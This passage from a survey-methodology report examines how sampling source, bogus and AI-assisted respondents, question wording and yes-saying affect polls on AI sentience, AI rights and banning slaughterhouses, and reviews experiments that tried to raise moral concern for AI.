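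2. Combine the two samples' estimates, giving both samples equal weight, to get one effect for each trait.
3. Multiply each effect by the difference between the samples on that trait, and add up the results. This is the explained part.
4. Subtract the explained part from the actual gap. The remainder is roughly the gap that would be left if both samples had the same make-up.

**gap = sum of (difference in each trait × effect of that trait) + unexplained part**

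Suppose that 30% of the commercial sample and 60% of the Prolific sample have talked to an AI, and that people who have done so score 0.2 points higher on moral concern. That difference alone would put the commercial sample 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 points below Prolific. If the commercial sample is actually 0.43 points above, the explained part is −0.06, or −14% of the gap, and the unexplained part is 0.49, or 114%. The explained percentage is negative because the make-up of the samples should have produced a gap in the other direction.

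The last column below applies the published percentages to the gaps for the six AIMS indices.

| Index | Commercial panels | Prolific | Gap | Gap if the make-up were the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind Perception (0 to 100) | 45.61 | 40.62 | 4.99 | 7.20 |
| Moral Concern (1 to 5) | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Treatment (1 to 7) | 3.98 | 3.79 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Activism (1 to 7) | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
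| Caution (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Perceived Threat (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.47 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The measured traits explain 4.3% of the gap in moral concern. If both samples had the same mix of these traits, the gap would shrink only from 0.43 to 0.41, and the gaps on four of the other five indices would grow. One reason is that people who see and read more about AI tend to express more concern for it. Prolific's members see and read more about AI than the commercial sample, so they should have scored higher, but they scored lower.

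The unexplained part of the moral concern gap could come from traits that the survey didn't measure, such as curiosity, from traits that have different effects in the two samples, or from how people fill in questionnaires. Similarly, a pay gap that schooling and experience don't explain isn't necessarily caused by discrimination. Whatever the cause of the moral concern gap, researchers can't make a Prolific sample match a commercial one by adjusting for politics or use of AI.

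### Which sample is closer to the public?

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that Prolific may misestimate some attitudes to AI "compared to a nationally representative sample". But that sample is also opt-in, because Ipsos filled its quotas from people who had signed up. Prolific's members come mainly by word of mouth, including on social media, according to a company statement quoted in *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024). The study therefore shows that two opt-in samples gave different results, but not which one is wrong.

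The commercial sample matches the census on more traits, but in the decomposition, those traits account for almost none of the gap in moral concern. The better match on education and income is therefore a poor reason to think that its figure of 2.94 is closer to the truth than 2.51.

*Chain of Alignment* (2024) used a separate Prolific sample of Americans, balanced on gender, age and political party. They were more optimistic about AI than respondents to a 2023 survey by Pew, which recruits at random. This supports the idea that Prolific samples understate how threatened Americans feel by AI, but it is only one comparison and didn't cover moral concern or sentience.

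When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about costs, one of the researchers on Pauketat and colleagues' paper estimated that Ipsos costs 40% to 50% more than Prolific and takes perhaps twice as long. The researcher declined to favour either sample, a more cautious position than the paper's title takes.

### Higher on everything

The commercial sample scored higher on all six indices, including those that measure sympathy for AI (Treatment and Activism) and those that mostly measure wariness of it (Caution and Perceived Threat). This is odd because, in the 2023 AIMS supplement, people who saw AI as threatening tended to care less about how people treated it.

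A stronger habit of agreeing would produce this pattern, since agreeing always raises the score on the four indices that use statements. The other two indices use sliders, where the equivalent habit would be to drag the slider towards the high end. Pauketat and colleagues did not test whether this habit explains part of the gap, so that explanation is an inference from the scoring and the pattern of results.

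Random clicking explains the differences between the samples less well. Random answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale, and so do people with no opinion, whom the AIMS researchers score at the midpoint of 4. Either could explain why the commercial sample was closer to the middle on Mind Perception, Moral Concern, Treatment and Activism. But on Caution and Perceived Threat, where both samples were above the middle, the commercial sample was further from it, whereas more random answers would have brought it closer.

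Some of the other results are evidence against yes-saying in the commercial sample. Fewer people there than on Prolific said that sentient AI could ever be possible. They were also less likely to say that they owned an AI device or a smart device, or that they worked with AI. Prolific's members may really own more gadgets, so these answers don't rule out a habit of agreeing, but they make a very strong one unlikely. Some of Prolific's own answers are also odd, since 32% of its respondents said they had read a book about AI ethics or the moral status of AI, which is hard to believe of any cross-section of Americans.

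Anyone could use the published data to test whether yes-saying explains the gaps between the samples. Pauketat and colleagues also asked whether people agree that "Humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want to". That view is hard to reconcile with the view that it is wrong to reprogram a sentient AI without its consent. If many more people in the commercial sample agreed with both statements, yes-saying would be the likely cause. If removing those people closed most of the gaps, that would be strong evidence for this explanation.

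### Bogus respondents

Survey researchers call people who just want the payment and make no effort to answer truthfully "bogus respondents". Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reported a test that Pew ran on 11,114 US adults from an opt-in marketplace in November 2024, while the two AIMS samples were also being surveyed.

Pew included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist, and 9% said they had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920. Another 8% said they had served on a type of icebreaker of which the United States built only two, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Altogether, 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions.

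Bogus respondents also tend to say yes. In Mercer's data, 7% of people answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon things. Removing everyone who fell for a trap cut this to 1%. In Pew's 2023 comparison of survey methods, the figure was 8% in the opt-in samples and 1% to 2% in the panels that Pew and others recruited at random.

A rough calculation shows what this could do to AIMS. Suppose that Prolific's figures are correct, and that the commercial sample differs only in that 7% of its members say yes to everything:

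| Result | Prolific | Prolific plus 7% who always say yes | Commercial panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks some current AI is sentient | 11% | 17% | 17% |
| Supports a ban | 57% | 60% | 66% |
| Thinks sentient AI could ever be possible | 41% | 45% | 35% |

Yes-saying at this rate could explain the whole gap in the belief that sentient AI already exists, but only a third of the gap on the ban. It would also have pushed the answers about possibility in the wrong direction. If the same 7% dragged every slider to the top, they would produce about two-fifths of the gap in moral concern. So even on assumptions that favour this explanation, the samples must also differ in some other way.

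The assumptions are generous. Pew didn't test the panels that AIMS uses. The AIMS researchers also include an attention check, though Mercer notes that many such checks miss most bogus respondents. Bogus respondents also favour answers near the top of a list. In Pew's test, answers gained an average of 7 points when they came first. On a scale that starts with "strongly disagree", this habit would work against yes-saying and lower agreement.

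The calculation also shows why estimates of rare beliefs are the most vulnerable to error. If 7% of a sample says yes to everything, a belief that 11% of people hold looks over 50% more common than it is, while the estimate for a belief that 57% hold barely changes. In one widely reported opt-in poll, about one in five young American adults agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the true figure closer to 3%, UnHerd reported. The AIMS finding that one in six Americans thinks some AI is already sentient also concerns a minority belief that people express by choosing "yes", so it is probably less reliable than the finding that most people with an opinion support a ban.

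Survey respondents who look like bots are often people in other countries who speak little English and want the money, according to the survey researcher Leib Litman. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how he found social networks where people trade advice on getting into surveys, along with Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale.

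### Could AI have written the answers?

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that an AI agent can complete surveys convincingly and pass standard quality checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that completing a survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks it over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer, but they are right that a demonstration can't show how often AI agents complete surveys in practice.

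The most direct evidence on how often online participants use AI to answer surveys covers the period of the AIMS comparison. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to their survey records. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1% involved help from ChatGPT, with no detectable rise over time. 5% of the workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or an exact answer, the kinds of answer AIMS collects.

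The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week are more likely than others to use it on a survey. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a much higher figure from a Prolific pilot, in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. But copying text isn't proof of using AI, and few people would paste a slider question into a chatbot, because AI saves the most effort on open-ended questions.

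Mercer judged that AI probably wrote about 1% of the answers that opt-in panels outside Prolific typed in Pew's November 2024 survey, although subtler cases may have gone unnoticed. If AI produced 1% of the answers in either AIMS sample, it could have moved a percentage by at most one point, which is too little to explain a 9-point gap on the ban.

AI agents answering surveys are a bigger concern for later surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran the tests for AI agents discussed earlier. They also gave the tests to people who took the survey in person, and 2.4% failed. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly different from the in-person rate, and 11.8% on Cint, a large survey marketplace. They did not test Ipsos, Dynata or Disqo.

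Zhang and colleagues also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. On the worst platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, removing the suspected AI responses lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22. Some respondents who failed may have been humans who used AI and saw nothing wrong with it. Either way, contamination distorted the measurement of an attitude to AI, so it could also distort AIMS results.

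### What a random sample would settle

No published survey appears to have put the AIMS questions to a random sample of Americans. Such a survey is feasible, because pollsters already run randomly recruited panels. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* explains that members of Pew's panel take fewer than two surveys a month on average, so they would earn very little by cheating.

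Surveying about 1,000 people from a panel like this, in the same weeks as new commercial and Prolific samples, would be enough to distinguish 57% support for a ban from 66%. If the random sample's results were close to Prolific's, AIMS would have been overstating both sympathy for AI and fear of it. The trend since 2021 could still be real if the commercial panels had overstated them by a similar amount each time. If the results were close to the commercial panels', researchers would have to reinterpret the many studies that use Prolific, including the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the experiment on which AIs people would least like to harm, and Rethink Priorities' 2022 study of slaughterhouse bans. The results could also fall outside the range between the two, since two opt-in samples can be wrong in the same direction.

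Random recruitment would remove most bogus respondents, but some sincere ones would still agree with statements regardless of their content. Half of the random sample would therefore still need reversed statements, such as "Sentient robots/AIs do not deserve to be included in the moral circle". Pew warns that random recruitment doesn't guarantee a good poll, and that some recent election polls with random samples were far off because the pollsters had weighted them badly.

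## Why did support for banning slaughterhouses shrink when the question was rewritten?

Rewriting a question can change a survey's result much more than recruiting people from a different source. The best documented example comes from AFT, the Sentience Institute's other survey, which covers animals and food. Almost half of the Americans who gave an opinion in AFT supported a ban on slaughterhouses. That figure hardly changed in later waves, or when university researchers repeated the survey. But when Rethink Priorities described the ban as a proposed law and gave arguments on both sides, only 8% to 20% of respondents supported it.

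### A result that surprised its own researchers

*Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) reported how 1,094 US adults recruited by Ipsos responded to the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses". They chose one of six answers or "no opinion", as in AIMS. Two similar statements covered factory farming and animal farming as a whole. Before the survey began, the researchers recorded, for each result, a range they were 80% sure would contain it.

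| Ban on | Predicted range | Support among those with an opinion | Support among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory farming | 31% to 64% | 49% | 42% |
| Slaughterhouses | 15% to 42% | 47% | 43% |
| All animal farming | 4% to 30% | 33% | 30% |

The survey had an unusually strict attention check, a question about donations that told respondents to select four dollars. The researchers excluded the 46% of 2,438 submissions that failed it, so careless answering is not an obvious explanation.

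The same people also gave an answer that is hard to reconcile with a ban. Among those with an opinion, 97.5% agreed that eating animals or being vegetarian is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them which to do. Only 2.5% disagreed, so at least 45 of the 47 percentage points of support for closing slaughterhouses must have come from people who also agreed that diet is a personal choice (ignoring small differences in who had an opinion on each statement).

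That is not quite a contradiction, because the item on personal choice joins two claims, and some people may have agreed mainly because they dislike being lectured about food. A ban on American slaughterhouses would also leave imported meat legal. But very few people can have been thinking of imports, and a ban would make meat much scarcer and more expensive for nearly everyone who supported it.

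Animal advocates took the result as a reason to be bolder. One stated aim of the survey was to find out whether advocates should use stronger messages, such as "end animal farming" instead of "end battery cages", and Anthis concluded that stronger proposals might succeed. Rethink Priorities collected several other examples. Lewis Bollard wrote in the farm animal newsletter of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that the results might show broad support for reforms. Animal Ask, which advises campaigners, said the results could justify "bold ballot initiatives" if accurate. The writer Tobias Baumann cited them as evidence that campaigners were wrong to focus on asking individuals to change their diets.

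### The same question, asked again

Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray ran a monthly survey of food shoppers at Oklahoma State University. More than 90% of Americans regularly eat meat, and they wrote in *Food Demand Survey* (2018) that AFT's finding "frankly seemed outrageous". They repeated the AFT questions almost exactly with a new sample of at least 1,000 people, and 47% agreed with the ban, compared with the 42% they quoted from AFT. Answers to the other questions were also about the same.

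Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses charities for donors, wrote that the Oklahoma results provided "significant validation" of the original survey. The results ruled out a fluke or an unusual sample. But a direct replication asks the same question, so respondents can misunderstand it in the same way, and the results could not show that 47% of Americans actually wanted to ban slaughterhouses.

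Norwood and Murray added one new question, which asked everyone who had agreed with the ban whether they had been aware that slaughterhouses turn livestock into meat, and that without them "you would not be able to consume meat". About 27% said no. Counting all of them as opponents lowers support from 47% to 34% (0.47 × 0.73).

That figure could be too high or too low. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people have an obvious reason to say they understood a statement they have just agreed with, because admitting they didn't would be embarrassing. The follow-up question also gave them the information they were supposed to have known already. But some of the 27% might still have supported the ban after learning what it meant, and Norwood and Murray counted all of them as opponents. A better check would have asked people what a slaughterhouse does before telling them.

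Norwood and Murray still considered 34% very high. They concluded that the AFT result did not come from a biased sample or a flawed method, and that most Americans eat meat but dislike the idea of slaughterhouses.

### The later AFT waves

The Sentience Institute repeated the Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) survey in 2019, 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2025. Among those with an opinion, 45% supported banning slaughterhouses in 2020 and 49% did in 2021. In the 2021 wave, Ladak and Anthis (2022) also found 53% support for a ban on factory farming and 39% for a ban on all animal farming.

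*Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2021) tracked the overall trend by combining several items into an index of opposition to animal farming, scored on a seven-point scale. The index was an estimated 0.17 points higher in 2019 than in 2017, a significant rise, but was back at its 2017 level by 2020. In 2021 it was 0.13 points above its 2017 level, which was not a significant difference.

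Anthis and Ladak (2026) published the answers of all 7,165 people from the six waves in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025*. These data could also help measure yes-saying. The original survey avoided most reversed statements to limit confusion, a choice Anthis admitted being torn about. But Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026) lists "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses" among the AFT items, along with a reversed version of the statement about discomfort with how the food industry uses animals.

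Suppose that 49% of people with an opinion agree with "I support a ban" and, to use an invented figure, 65% agree with "I oppose a ban". These figures add up to 114%, so they can't both be right. The reversed statement implies that support is 35% (100% minus 65%). If yes-saying inflates agreement with both statements equally, the best estimate of support is halfway between 49% and 35%, or 42%. Researchers could do the same calculation with the real figure for the reversed statement.

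### Adding "and will stop eating meat"

Norwood and Murray suspected that the order of the AFT questions encouraged people to sound less fond of meat than they are. Seven other statements came before the one on slaughterhouses, including "I have some discomfort with the way animals are used in the food industry". Someone who has just agreed with that may feel hypocritical defending slaughterhouses.

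Britton and Norwood (2022), in *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?*, tested this idea in a 2019 survey of 2,354 Americans from an opt-in panel. They distinguished the "ideal self", or what a person aspires to, from the "common self", or how the person usually behaves. Statements about animals' pain and about eating more plants appealed to the ideal self. The three statements on bans were meant to appeal to the common self. They randomised which set came first and sometimes put neutral statements, such as one about reality television, between the two sets.

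The order of the questions hardly mattered, so AFT's fixed order is a poor explanation for its result. Britton and Norwood scored each person's recent questions on a scale from −3.41 (all about the common self) to 3.41 (all about the ideal self), giving more weight to the most recent. Each extra point raised agreement with the food statements about the common self by 0.04 points out of 7, so moving from one end of the scale to the other would raise it by only about 0.27 points. Part of that effect seems to have been habit, since people who had been agreeing tended to continue.

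A change to the wording had a larger effect. About half of the respondents saw the original AFT statements on bans, while the rest saw versions that stated a consequence. The statement on slaughterhouses became "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat".

The paper reports a significant fall in agreement for the three extended statements together, but it gives no percentages for slaughterhouses alone. The figures in circulation, 26% and 18%, come from a quick calculation that a Rethink Priorities researcher made from data that Norwood supplied. Norwood could not confirm them. They cover 1,528 people:

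| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Neither or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I support a ban on slaughterhouses" | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| The same, with "and will stop eating meat" | 18% | 58% | 24% |

If the figures are right, the 8-point fall in agreement is too large to put down to chance (*z* is about 3.9). But disagreement rose by 22 points, so most of the change came from people who would have stayed neutral about closing slaughterhouses if the statement hadn't mentioned their own diet.

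The table also helps to explain why only 26% agreed with the unchanged statement here, compared with 43% in AFT. Britton and Norwood used a seven-point scale with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle, an option AFT does not offer. Among people who took a side, 42% agreed (26.5 ÷ 63), not far below AFT's 47%. Once neutral answers are excluded, the original finding largely held when a third team used the same wording.

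The added words, however, test more than understanding. People learn from them that a ban would affect their meals, but agreeing also means making a personal promise. A meat-eater who would vote for a ban but resent giving up bacon, or who would plan to buy imported bacon, would have to reject the extended statement. The promise also doesn't apply to vegetarians, who already eat no meat.

### A proposal with arguments for and against

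In 2022, Rethink Priorities changed far more of the question. Its respondents read that some members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal, with a short definition of a slaughterhouse as a place where farmed animals die to become meat. They then read a case for each side:

- **Supporters** said that it is wrong to kill animals and that no way of killing them for meat is humane.
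- **Opponents** said that people have a right to eat meat, that current practices are humane and keep meat affordable, and that the law can prevent inhumane killing without a ban.

Respondents could answer "support", "oppose" or "don't know". In July, 700 people recruited through Prolific took part in a preregistered experiment, and half also had to explain their reasons. In August and September, the researchers put the version that asked for reasons to a larger Prolific sample, as part of a survey about rodent poisons. They weighted all the main results to match the US population.

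| Survey | People | Support (95% interval) | Oppose | Don't know | Support before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, no reasons requested | 350 | 20.4% (11.0% to 34.7%) | 62.7% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| Experiment, reasons requested | 350 | 7.9% (4.3% to 14.0%) | 75.3% | 16.9% | 11.5% |
| Larger survey, reasons requested | 2,698 | 15.7% (13.0% to 18.8%) | 67.7% | 16.6% | 16.6% |

Support was far lower in every version than in AFT. Even the top of the widest interval, 34.7%, is below the 43% of all AFT respondents who supported a ban. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in the nine months between AFT's 2021 wave and the experiment.

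It is much less clear that asking for reasons lowered support. The weighted gap was 12.5 points, but the weighting was very heavy. Judging by the width of the interval, the 350 people who did not have to give reasons provided about as much precision as an unweighted sample of 45. Before weighting, the gap was 5 points, just short of significance (*z* is about 1.9). The larger survey later asked for reasons too and found 15.7% support, twice the 7.9% among people in the experiment who had to give reasons. Rethink Priorities suggested that the larger survey's many questions about rodents had made people more pro-animal. That is possible, but Britton and Norwood found only small order effects, which counts against it. A simpler explanation is that the 7.9% was low by chance.

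The 15.7% is therefore the best single figure for this wording, but nobody knows how much it depends on the particular arguments, so it would be a mistake to call it the true level of support for a ban. Rethink Priorities acknowledged this and said that further work could vary the arguments.

### Is any wording neutral?

Jacy Reese Anthis welcomed the new data but disputed their interpretation. In a reply to Rethink Priorities, Anthis argued that every wording influences people's answers and that none is objectively correct or biased. A simple statement has the advantage of resembling what readers imagine when they see a percentage in a headline. On this view, the wording with arguments was a different question, framed in terms that favoured opponents of the ban, and not a better measure of what people really thought. Most meat-eaters reject the premise that "it is wrong to kill animals",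 but nearly all accept that "people have a right to eat meat".

Anthis also had a counterexample, which suggests that presenting both sides does not have to produce a low figure. A question in the 2021 AFT survey said that some people want to ban all animal farming and move to plant-based and cultured foods (meat grown from cells) to reduce harm to humans and animals. It said that others want to keep using animals to provide the conventional meat that consumers are used to. Respondents placed themselves between the two positions on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average was 4.12, on the side of a ban.

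But this average probably doesn't measure support for a ban. In the same wave, only 39% of those with an opinion agreed with the plain statement "I support a ban on animal farming". Since the average still leaned towards a ban, respondents probably took the scale to mean something milder, such as wanting less animal farming than there is now. Rethink Priorities may have tilted its question against the ban, but this one favoured the ban by promising a replacement for meat and giving opponents a weak argument, that people are used to meat.

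A more fundamental disagreement is whether people have an opinion for surveys to measure. Anthis cited a long tradition of scepticism in social science, including the sociologists Herbert Blumer and Pierre Bourdieu, who held that public opinion, as pollsters understand it, does not exist. Many survey researchers accept the more modest claim, made by Britton and Norwood, that people often have no fixed answers to survey questions and have to construct them on the spot. A person who has never considered abolishing slaughterhouses has no existing level of support that a better question could reveal.

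Some wordings are still better than others. Someone who backs a ban without realising that it would end most meat production is judging a different policy from someone who knows. Wording that corrects a factual mistake like this is better for almost any purpose. Deciding which arguments to include is harder, because it depends on what the survey is for. A campaign group that wants to predict a referendum needs wording close to what voters would hear, which would certainly include the meat industry's arguments. A researcher who wants to know how people feel about slaughterhouses without hearing counterarguments might reasonably prefer the AFT statement.

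The two sides also disagreed about what the results meant for advocates. Anthis thought that the results, taken with real ballots such as a local vote in Sioux Falls, should still make the typical advocate somewhat more radical. The Rethink Priorities team replied that 16% support would encourage only someone who had expected almost none, and that many advocates had been relying on figures near 45%. The team's argument is stronger because, whatever one thinks of the wording, a proposal that 68% of people oppose after hearing a few sentences from each side is a risky choice for a ballot.

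### Too many changes at once

Rethink Priorities changed the definition, the arguments, the answer options and the source of respondents at once, so its study can't show which of them lowered support. It also asked about a bill in Congress instead of a general sentiment, and some people who dislike slaughterhouses may also dislike federal bans. Comparing the studies gives some clues.

| Study | Wording | Support among everyone | Support among those who took a side |
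|---|---|---|---|
| AFT, 2017 | Plain statement | 43% | 47% |
| Britton and Norwood, 2019 data | Plain statement, with a neutral option | 26% | 42% |
| Britton and Norwood, 2019 data | "and will stop eating meat" | 18% | 24% |
| Rethink Priorities, experiment | Proposal and arguments | 20% | 25% |
| Rethink Priorities, larger survey | Proposal, arguments and reasons | 16% | 19% |

**Answer options.** Offering a neutral option can greatly reduce the share of all respondents who agree, but it has much less effect on the ratio of agreement to disagreement. Rethink Priorities offered "don't know" and AFT offers "no opinion", but neither includes a neutral position, so the difference between those options probably matters little. Reducing six levels of agreement to "support" or "oppose" could matter more, because someone who would have ticked "somewhat agree" has to decide whether that amounts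 to supporting a law.

Recruiting from Prolific should have raised support for a ban, because Prolific has more liberals and vegetarians, and in AFT both groups are more opposed to animal farming. In AIMS, however, the make-up of a sample was a poor guide to its answers. The two AIMS samples differed by 9 points on the AI ban, and a gap that large would explain only about a third of the fall from 43% to 16%.

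Adding five words about the ban's consequences lowered support among people who took a side from 42% to 24%, almost exactly the level Rethink Priorities' experiment found when it didn't ask for reasons. The match may be a coincidence, because the experiment's interval is wide. Still, this is the only change in content that anyone has tested by random assignment, and it was enough to produce most of the drop. The most likely explanation is that people who agree with the plain statement mainly object to cruelty, and their support fades when a question makes clear that the ban is about meat.

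Ruth, the imaginary respondent from earlier, shows how this could happen. She eats chicken and hates the thought of animals in pain. The word "slaughterhouse" makes her think of blood and terror, so she agrees with a ban as she would agree with a ban on cruelty. But she opposes a bill when she reads that it would take chicken off the shelves and that the law can prevent inhumane killing in other ways. Her feelings about animals and eating meat are the same both times.

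Other AFT answers fit this account. In 2017, 70% of those with an opinion felt some discomfort about how the food industry uses animals, but 75% believed that the animal products they bought usually came from humanely treated animals. People who hold both views can condemn slaughterhouses without connecting them to the meat they buy.

Some of the support for closing slaughterhouses may also be a reaction to the word "slaughterhouse." Berglund and Hardy (2026), in *Animal Factory, Factory Farm, Or Something Else?*, tested a range of terms for animal agriculture on behalf of advocates. Vegan FTA's *The Term “Animal Factory” Triggers a Stronger Public Response Than “Factory Farm”* (2026) reported that US adults reacted more negatively to "animal factory" than to "factory farm," although both terms describe the same farms.

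An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying three features of the question within one sample: whether it states the effect on meat, whether it includes arguments, and whether it offers six answers or two. That makes eight versions. With 2,400 people, each comparison would have 1,200 on each side, enough to detect an effect of about 4 points.

### Could the same thing happen to support for AI rights?

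AIMS comes from the same institute as AFT and asks many of its questions in the same way.

| Feature | AFT in 2017 | AIMS |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Agree or disagree, with no neutral answer | The same |
| People with no opinion | Left out of the percentages | The same |
| Arguments or costs | None given with the plain statements | None given with the statements on rights and bans |
| Definitions | Explains "factory farm" but not "slaughterhouse" | Explains "sentient" and "robots/AIs" but not "legal rights" or "moral circle" |
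| Order of questions | Fixed | Random within most sections |
| Respondents' own habits | Nearly all eat meat | Most don't think they have ever met a sentient AI |

The random order is an improvement, though order turned out to be a minor problem. The shared format is more worrying because a respondent can agree that sentient AI should have legal rights without considering what anyone would give up, just as AFT respondents could support banning slaughterhouses without considering meat.

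The last row of the table makes the AI results harder to check. Researchers doubted the slaughterhouse figure because they knew what Americans eat. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how Americans treat sentient machines, so an equally inflated figure for AI rights would not seem implausible.

The same arithmetic can be used to check answers about AI. In the 2026 AIMS wave, 31% of people with an opinion supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 85% of respondents wanted AI to be subservient to humans. At least 16 of those 31 points must come from people who agreed with both, again ignoring differences in who answered. That minimum is about half of the supporters of AI rights, compared with nearly all of the supporters of a slaughterhouse ban. The two views about AI are also easier to reconcile. The law protects dogs from cruelty, and few people think this stops dogs from being subordinate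 to their owners.

No published experiment appears to have shown some people the AIMS statement on legal rights and others the same statement with a consequence or opposing arguments added. A statement similar to Britton and Norwood's would be "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs, even if I could no longer switch mine off". Researchers could also follow Rethink Priorities by describing a bill and including a paragraph of arguments from each side.

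The nearest evidence, from the other teams' surveys, is mixed. Support for legal rights barely changed when two of those teams asked about them in different words, a kind of test the slaughterhouse result never passed. But neither team mentioned a downside, so all three surveys could share the same weakness. Support for banning sentient AI looks more like the slaughterhouse case, since it was much lower when Dreksler and colleagues asked about a government ban.

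A fuller question wouldn't necessarily lower support for AI rights. "Ban" and "slaughterhouse" have fairly definite meanings, and most people disliked the detail they had overlooked. "Legal rights" is much vaguer. Some of the people who now disagree may be picturing robots voting, and they might support a bill that only outlawed cruelty to AIs.

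## Do experiments that try to raise concern for AI replicate?

Researchers have used facts, stories and conversations to try to raise people's concern for AI. Some of these experiments changed people's answers, at least for a few minutes, but no outside team appears to have repeated any of them.

To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers report a standardised effect size, usually called *d* or *g*:

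**effect size = difference between two averages ÷ standard deviation**

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Four messages about robot rights

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 US users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk about eleven rights that future AIs and robots might hold, including the right to sue, own assets, speak freely, earn wages, have a nationality and be protected from cruel treatment. People answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They then read one of four messages, which took about a minute and a half on average, and answered questions about the same eleven rights again.

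| Message | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Some nonhumans, such as companies and a river in New Zealand, already have legal rights | 306 | 0.44 |
| Legal personhood is not only for humans | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholars disagree about what legal personhood requires | 286 | 0.14 |
| Women, enslaved people and children have had fewer rights than other humans | 382 | 0.13 |

At first, people on average opposed ten of the eleven rights and favoured only protection from cruelty, with an average of 0.17. The messages made them less opposed to the other ten, but not supportive of any. For example, the average for the right to sue and be sued rose from −0.83 to −0.55.

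Everyone read a message, so the experiment can't show how much the answers would have changed if people had answered twice without reading one. But a computer assigned the messages at random, so comparisons between them are fair. The strongest message raised support by 0.28 points more than the weakest, on a scale spanning 4 points. If the weakest message had no effect, that difference is the strongest message's full effect.

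Some respondents may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Respondents could easily guess the purpose of a message about rivers with legal rights when they answered the same questions about robots before and after it. Lima and colleagues argue that this bias was minimal, partly because answers moved consistently in one direction. But respondents trying to please the researchers would also have moved in one direction, since all four messages leaned towards granting rights.

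It is also doubtful that the messages raised moral concern. The message about nonhumans increased support most for the rights to sue, make contracts and own assets, and it had told people that companies can sue and make contracts. Companies aren't given these rights because they might suffer, so supporting them for AI need not reflect moral concern. None of the messages significantly changed support for protection from cruelty, the right closest to moral concern. That support averaged 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2, so it had plenty of room to rise, although the researchers suggest it had little.

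The team repeated the experiment with 164 people who matched the US population on gender, age and region. The two samples ranked the rights similarly, with a correlation of 0.86 before the messages and 0.66 after, which supports the finding about which rights people favour. The repeat provides little evidence about persuasion, because the researchers did not compare how much each message changed views in the two samples, and only about 40 people in the smaller sample would have read each message.

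### Imagining life as a pig or an AI

Perspective taking means imagining what another individual thinks and feels. Many experiments have found that it improves attitudes to groups of people, such as the homeless. *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Intelligence* (Ladak, Wilks and Anthis), an early version of a paper published in 2023, tested whether it also improves attitudes to animals and machines.

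In one study, 271 Americans read about the life and slaughter of a farmed pig. In the other, 273 read about an emulation, a software copy of a human brain, that worked in a factory under unpleasant conditions until its owners shut it down. The researchers told a third of each sample to imagine how the character felt, told another third to stay objective, and gave the rest no instruction. Everyone then rated their moral concern from 1 to 7.

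| Average concern for | Imagine its feelings | No instruction | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed pigs | 5.12 | 4.72 | 4.93 |
| Emulations | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. However, people who imagined the emulation's feelings reported more empathy than those who stayed objective, and felt closer to it. People with more empathy and closeness also expressed more moral concern. It seems odd that the instruction could raise both feelings without raising concern, but this can happen if it also lowers concern in some other way:

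**total effect = effect through empathy + effect through closeness + everything else**

In the emulation study, imagining the emulation's feelings, rather than staying objective, had an estimated effect of +0.07 through empathy and +0.05 through closeness, in standardised units. The remaining effect was −0.14, so the total was practically zero, at −0.02 (published as −0.03 because of rounding).

Ladak and colleagues suggest that objectivity has its own benefit. Ruth, the imaginary respondent from earlier, might feel less for the emulation if she reads about it objectively, but she might also think more carefully and decide that it shouldn't matter whether a mind runs on cells or chips. If both happened, her concern would end up about where it started.

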